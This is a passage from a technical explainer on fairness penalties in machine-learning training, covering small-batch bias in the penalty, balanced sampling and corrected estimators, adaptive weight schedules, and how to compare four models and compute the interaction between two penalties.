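Papers also write the weight in different ways. *Counterfactual fairness* (2020) multiplies the task loss by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ, so a λ of 0.9 is equivalent to a weight of 9 in the formulas above. The gap that remains on validation data after each stage is more useful to report than the weight, because its meaning doesn't depend on the formula.

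### How small batches distort the penalty

If a group makes up a share π of the data, the chance that a random batch of B people contains none of them is (1 − π)^B, a formula that *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) applies to rare outcomes. For a group that makes up 0.5% of the data and a batch of 256, that is

0.995²⁵⁶ = 0.277

So 28% of batches contain nobody from the group, and another 36% contain exactly one person. An equalized odds penalty is even harder to estimate because it requires people from each group with each outcome. If 40% of the group have the outcome, those people are 0.2% of the data, and 60% of batches contain none of them.

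Small samples also make the penalty too large on average. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, prove this for a broad class of penalties. For a squared difference between two group averages, the expected value in a batch is

true gap² + variance in A / number from A + variance in B / number from B

Suppose predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, and a batch has 254 people from A and two from B. Even with no true gap, the expected penalty is 0.04/254 + 0.04/2 = 0.020, the same as for a true gap of 0.14. Training can lower this false penalty by making predictions within group B more alike and so less informative, which means a heavy penalty could harm the small group it was meant to help.

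In *fairret*'s tests, the average penalty was close to its value on the full data once batches reached about 1,024 people, and the researchers used 4,096 in their experiments to be safe. But they had merged small racial groups until each made up at least 1% of that dataset. A group half that size would need batches about twice as large to include the same number of members.

#### Remedies

**Balanced batches.** *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) draws half of each batch from each of two groups. In some cases, this cut the difference between the fairness gaps on training data and new data by a factor of ten. *FairBatch* (2020) adjusts each group's share of the batch during training. The sampler in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) keeps each combination of group and label in proportion to its share of the data. This helps less with very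 rare groups, because a group that makes up 0.5% of the data would get about one place in a batch of 256.

Balancing also gives small groups more influence over the task loss, so it is itself a fairness intervention. A team that wants to test only the penalty can compute it on a separate balanced sample and leave the main batch unchanged. Kliachkin and colleagues similarly sample equal numbers from every group when they estimate their fairness constraints.

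Rychener and colleagues extend each batch until it contains at least two people from each group, then use a formula that removes the upward error. In a test on synthetic data, the uncorrected version with batches of four stopped improving after about 500 examples, at a relatively high loss, while with batches of 50 it was still improving after 4,000. The corrected version worked well with small batches. However, if a group makes up 0.5% of the data, a batch needs 400 people on average to include two of its members.

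*A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) rewrites its penalty as a sum with one term per person, using extra numbers that training adjusts alongside the model. The method counts the groups once, in the full dataset, so a batch of any size gives a correct estimate on average. On the Adult income data, batches of four did almost as well as the full dataset. With batches of one, the three rival methods did no better than randomly replacing predictions with the most common outcome. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) also found that most other methods got worse with batches of two and eight.

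*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) steadies its estimate of the average loss with a running average, which keeps 99% of the old value and adds 1% of the new batch's. The method doesn't use group labels, but the same idea could apply to each group's average prediction. Each average would draw on roughly the last 100 batches, which contain about 128 members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the data. Older predictions come from an earlier version of the model, so the estimate lags when the model changes quickly. The paper's average also starts at zero, so after 100 batches it has covered only 63% of the distance to the true value.

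The order of the data matters as well. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that a small gap in every batch guarantees a small gap overall only if the groups' shares stay the same from batch to batch. Suppose one batch has 90 people from A and 10 from B, all with a prediction of 0.2, and the next has 10 from A and 90 from B, all with a prediction of 0.6. Neither batch has a gap, but the overall averages are 0.24 for A and 0.56 for B. Random shuffling makes this unlikely, but it could easily happen with transplant records in date order if the mix of patients had changed over the years.

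### Schedules and the search for weights

A penalty's strength can vary during training. *fairret* sets the penalty's weight to zero for the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, so that the model learns something before being constrained. This delay makes sense for distillation, where the student starts from scratch, but it is risky in end-to-end training if the distilled network can still change, because the gap could return before the second penalty begins.

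Another option is to let the weight respond to the gap. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026), which aims to reduce gender gaps in recognising emotion from speech, uses the rule

new weight = old weight + step × (gap on validation data − target gap)

and keeps the result between zero and a maximum. With a target of 0.03 and a step of 10, a gap of 0.08 raises the weight from 1 to 1.5. If the gap then falls to 0.02, the weight drops to 1.4.

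For a firm limit, Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that build the limit into training, chosen to suit the problem's structure and size. They consider this kind of adaptive rule a reasonable first choice for large neural networks with no structure that makes the limit easy to enforce directly. They compared it with fixed weights on a task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, across six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes did with the adaptive rule. Accuracy was 84% with the adaptive rule and 74% with the closest fixed weight that met the limit. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run, whereas the adaptive rule added about 5% to the time of one run.

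The adaptive rule can fail badly with small batches. If sampling noise alone produces an apparent gap of 0.14, the rule cannot reach a target of 0.03 and keeps raising the weight. So the validation set must be large enough to measure the gap well, and the team needs separate data for the final test.

The main problem with fixed weights is the number of combinations. Testing seven values for each of two weights takes 49 runs, compared with seven runs for a single weight. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) rejects hand-tuning for this reason in recommender systems with many fairness settings. Teams can reduce the number of runs by tuning the end-to-end weight first, since that penalty acts on the final prediction, and then trying a few distillation weights around the best setting. However, this could miss a good pair in which both weights are moderate.

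The team should choose penalty weights by the measured gap in decisions, not by the value of the penalty. In *Increasing Fairness in Predictions Using Bias Parity Score Based Loss Function Regularization* (2021), raising the weight improved fairness immediately and reduced accuracy only gradually. Beyond a certain weight, the penalty kept falling but the fairness measure no longer improved with it.

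### A fair test with four models

The four versions should have the same architecture, teacher, training data and number of training passes. They need only two distillation runs per random seed, because the team can distil one student with the penalty and one without, then put each through end-to-end training twice, with and without the second penalty. Using the same seeds for all four models reduces random variation in the comparison. Measuring the gap after distillation as well as at the end shows whether the first penalty failed or its effect faded during end-to-end training.

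The version with two penalties has an extra weight to tune, which can give it an unfair advantage. If each weight has seven candidate values, for example, that version gets 49 attempts and the version with one penalty gets seven, and the best of 49 will often beat the best of seven by luck alone. Both versions should therefore get the same number of attempts, with the one-penalty version using its extra attempts to tune other settings such as the learning rate. The team chooses the settings on validation data and uses the test data only once.

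The models also need to be equally accurate, because a lower gap may just reflect a stronger penalty. Kliachkin and colleagues compared several methods for predicting income in Oklahoma, with ten runs of each. On new data, ordinary training had an error rate of 20.9% and a parity score of 0.098, where lower is fairer. A *fairret* penalty gave 21.1% and 0.091, and one of the constrained methods gave 22.3% and 0.083. The constrained method was the fairest of the three but the least accurate, so these averages don't show that it offers a better trade-off. To test this, a team can vary the weights and compare the lowest gap each method achieves at a chosen accuracy. The model without penalties has no weight to vary, but the team can lower it to the same accuracy by randomly replacing some of its predictions with the most common outcome.

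If adaptive weights bring both penalised models to the same target gap, any benefit of the extra penalty should appear as higher accuracy.

#### Calculating the interaction

The interaction is the effect of both penalties together minus the sum of their separate effects. The following numbers are invented, and all four models are 80% accurate.

| Model | Demographic parity difference | Reduction |
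|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.100 | – |
| Distillation penalty only | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| End-to-end penalty only | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Both penalties | 0.040 | 0.060 |

interaction = 0.060 − (0.020 + 0.050) = −0.010

The negative interaction means that the penalties' effects partly overlap, whereas a positive one would mean that each penalty makes the other more effective. Adding the distillation penalty to the end-to-end penalty still lowers the gap from 0.050 to 0.040. Whether the extra penalty is worthwhile depends on how this 0.010 reduction compares with its drawbacks. The liver-transplant study provides this comparison between one penalty and two, but it can't be used to calculate the interaction because it has no version of the network without penalties.

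The interaction also depends on whether reductions in the gap are measured in absolute or proportional terms. In the example, the distillation penalty alone removes 20% of the gap and the end-to-end penalty alone removes 50%. If each removed the same proportion in combination, the remaining gap would be 0.100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.040, which matches the table, so there is no interaction on a proportional scale. In absolute terms, two effective penalties will often have a negative interaction because a gap can't fall below zero.

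An interaction is harder to measure than a single gap because it combines the errors of four averages. If each model's gap has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and the runs are independent, ten runs per model give the interaction a standard error of 2 × 0.01 / √10 ≈ 0.006. The −0.010 in the example could easily be due to chance. Forty runs per model would halve the standard error, and using the same seeds for all four models may reduce it further. More runs can't make up for a test set with too few people from a small group.

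### Cut-offs and group error rates

The test should include a fifth option, the model without penalties but with a separate cut-off for each group. The team sets these cut-offs on validation data, targeting the same fairness measure as the penalties. If the first-stage teacher is a usable model, as the boosted trees are in the liver study, it should get the same treatment. The comparison has to use the accuracy of the decisions, because cut-offs don't affect AUC. Even where a hospital can't use different cut-offs for different races, the result shows how much of the improvement depends on training.

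For all five models, the team should report the true and false positive rates in each group and the number of people each rate is based on. Suppose a second penalty raises the rate of positive predictions by one percentage point in a group of 1,000 people, 330 of whom have the outcome. That adds ten positive predictions. The true positive rate rises by about three points if all ten are correct, while the false positive rate rises by about 1.5 points if all ten are wrong. The demographic parity difference is the same in both cases.
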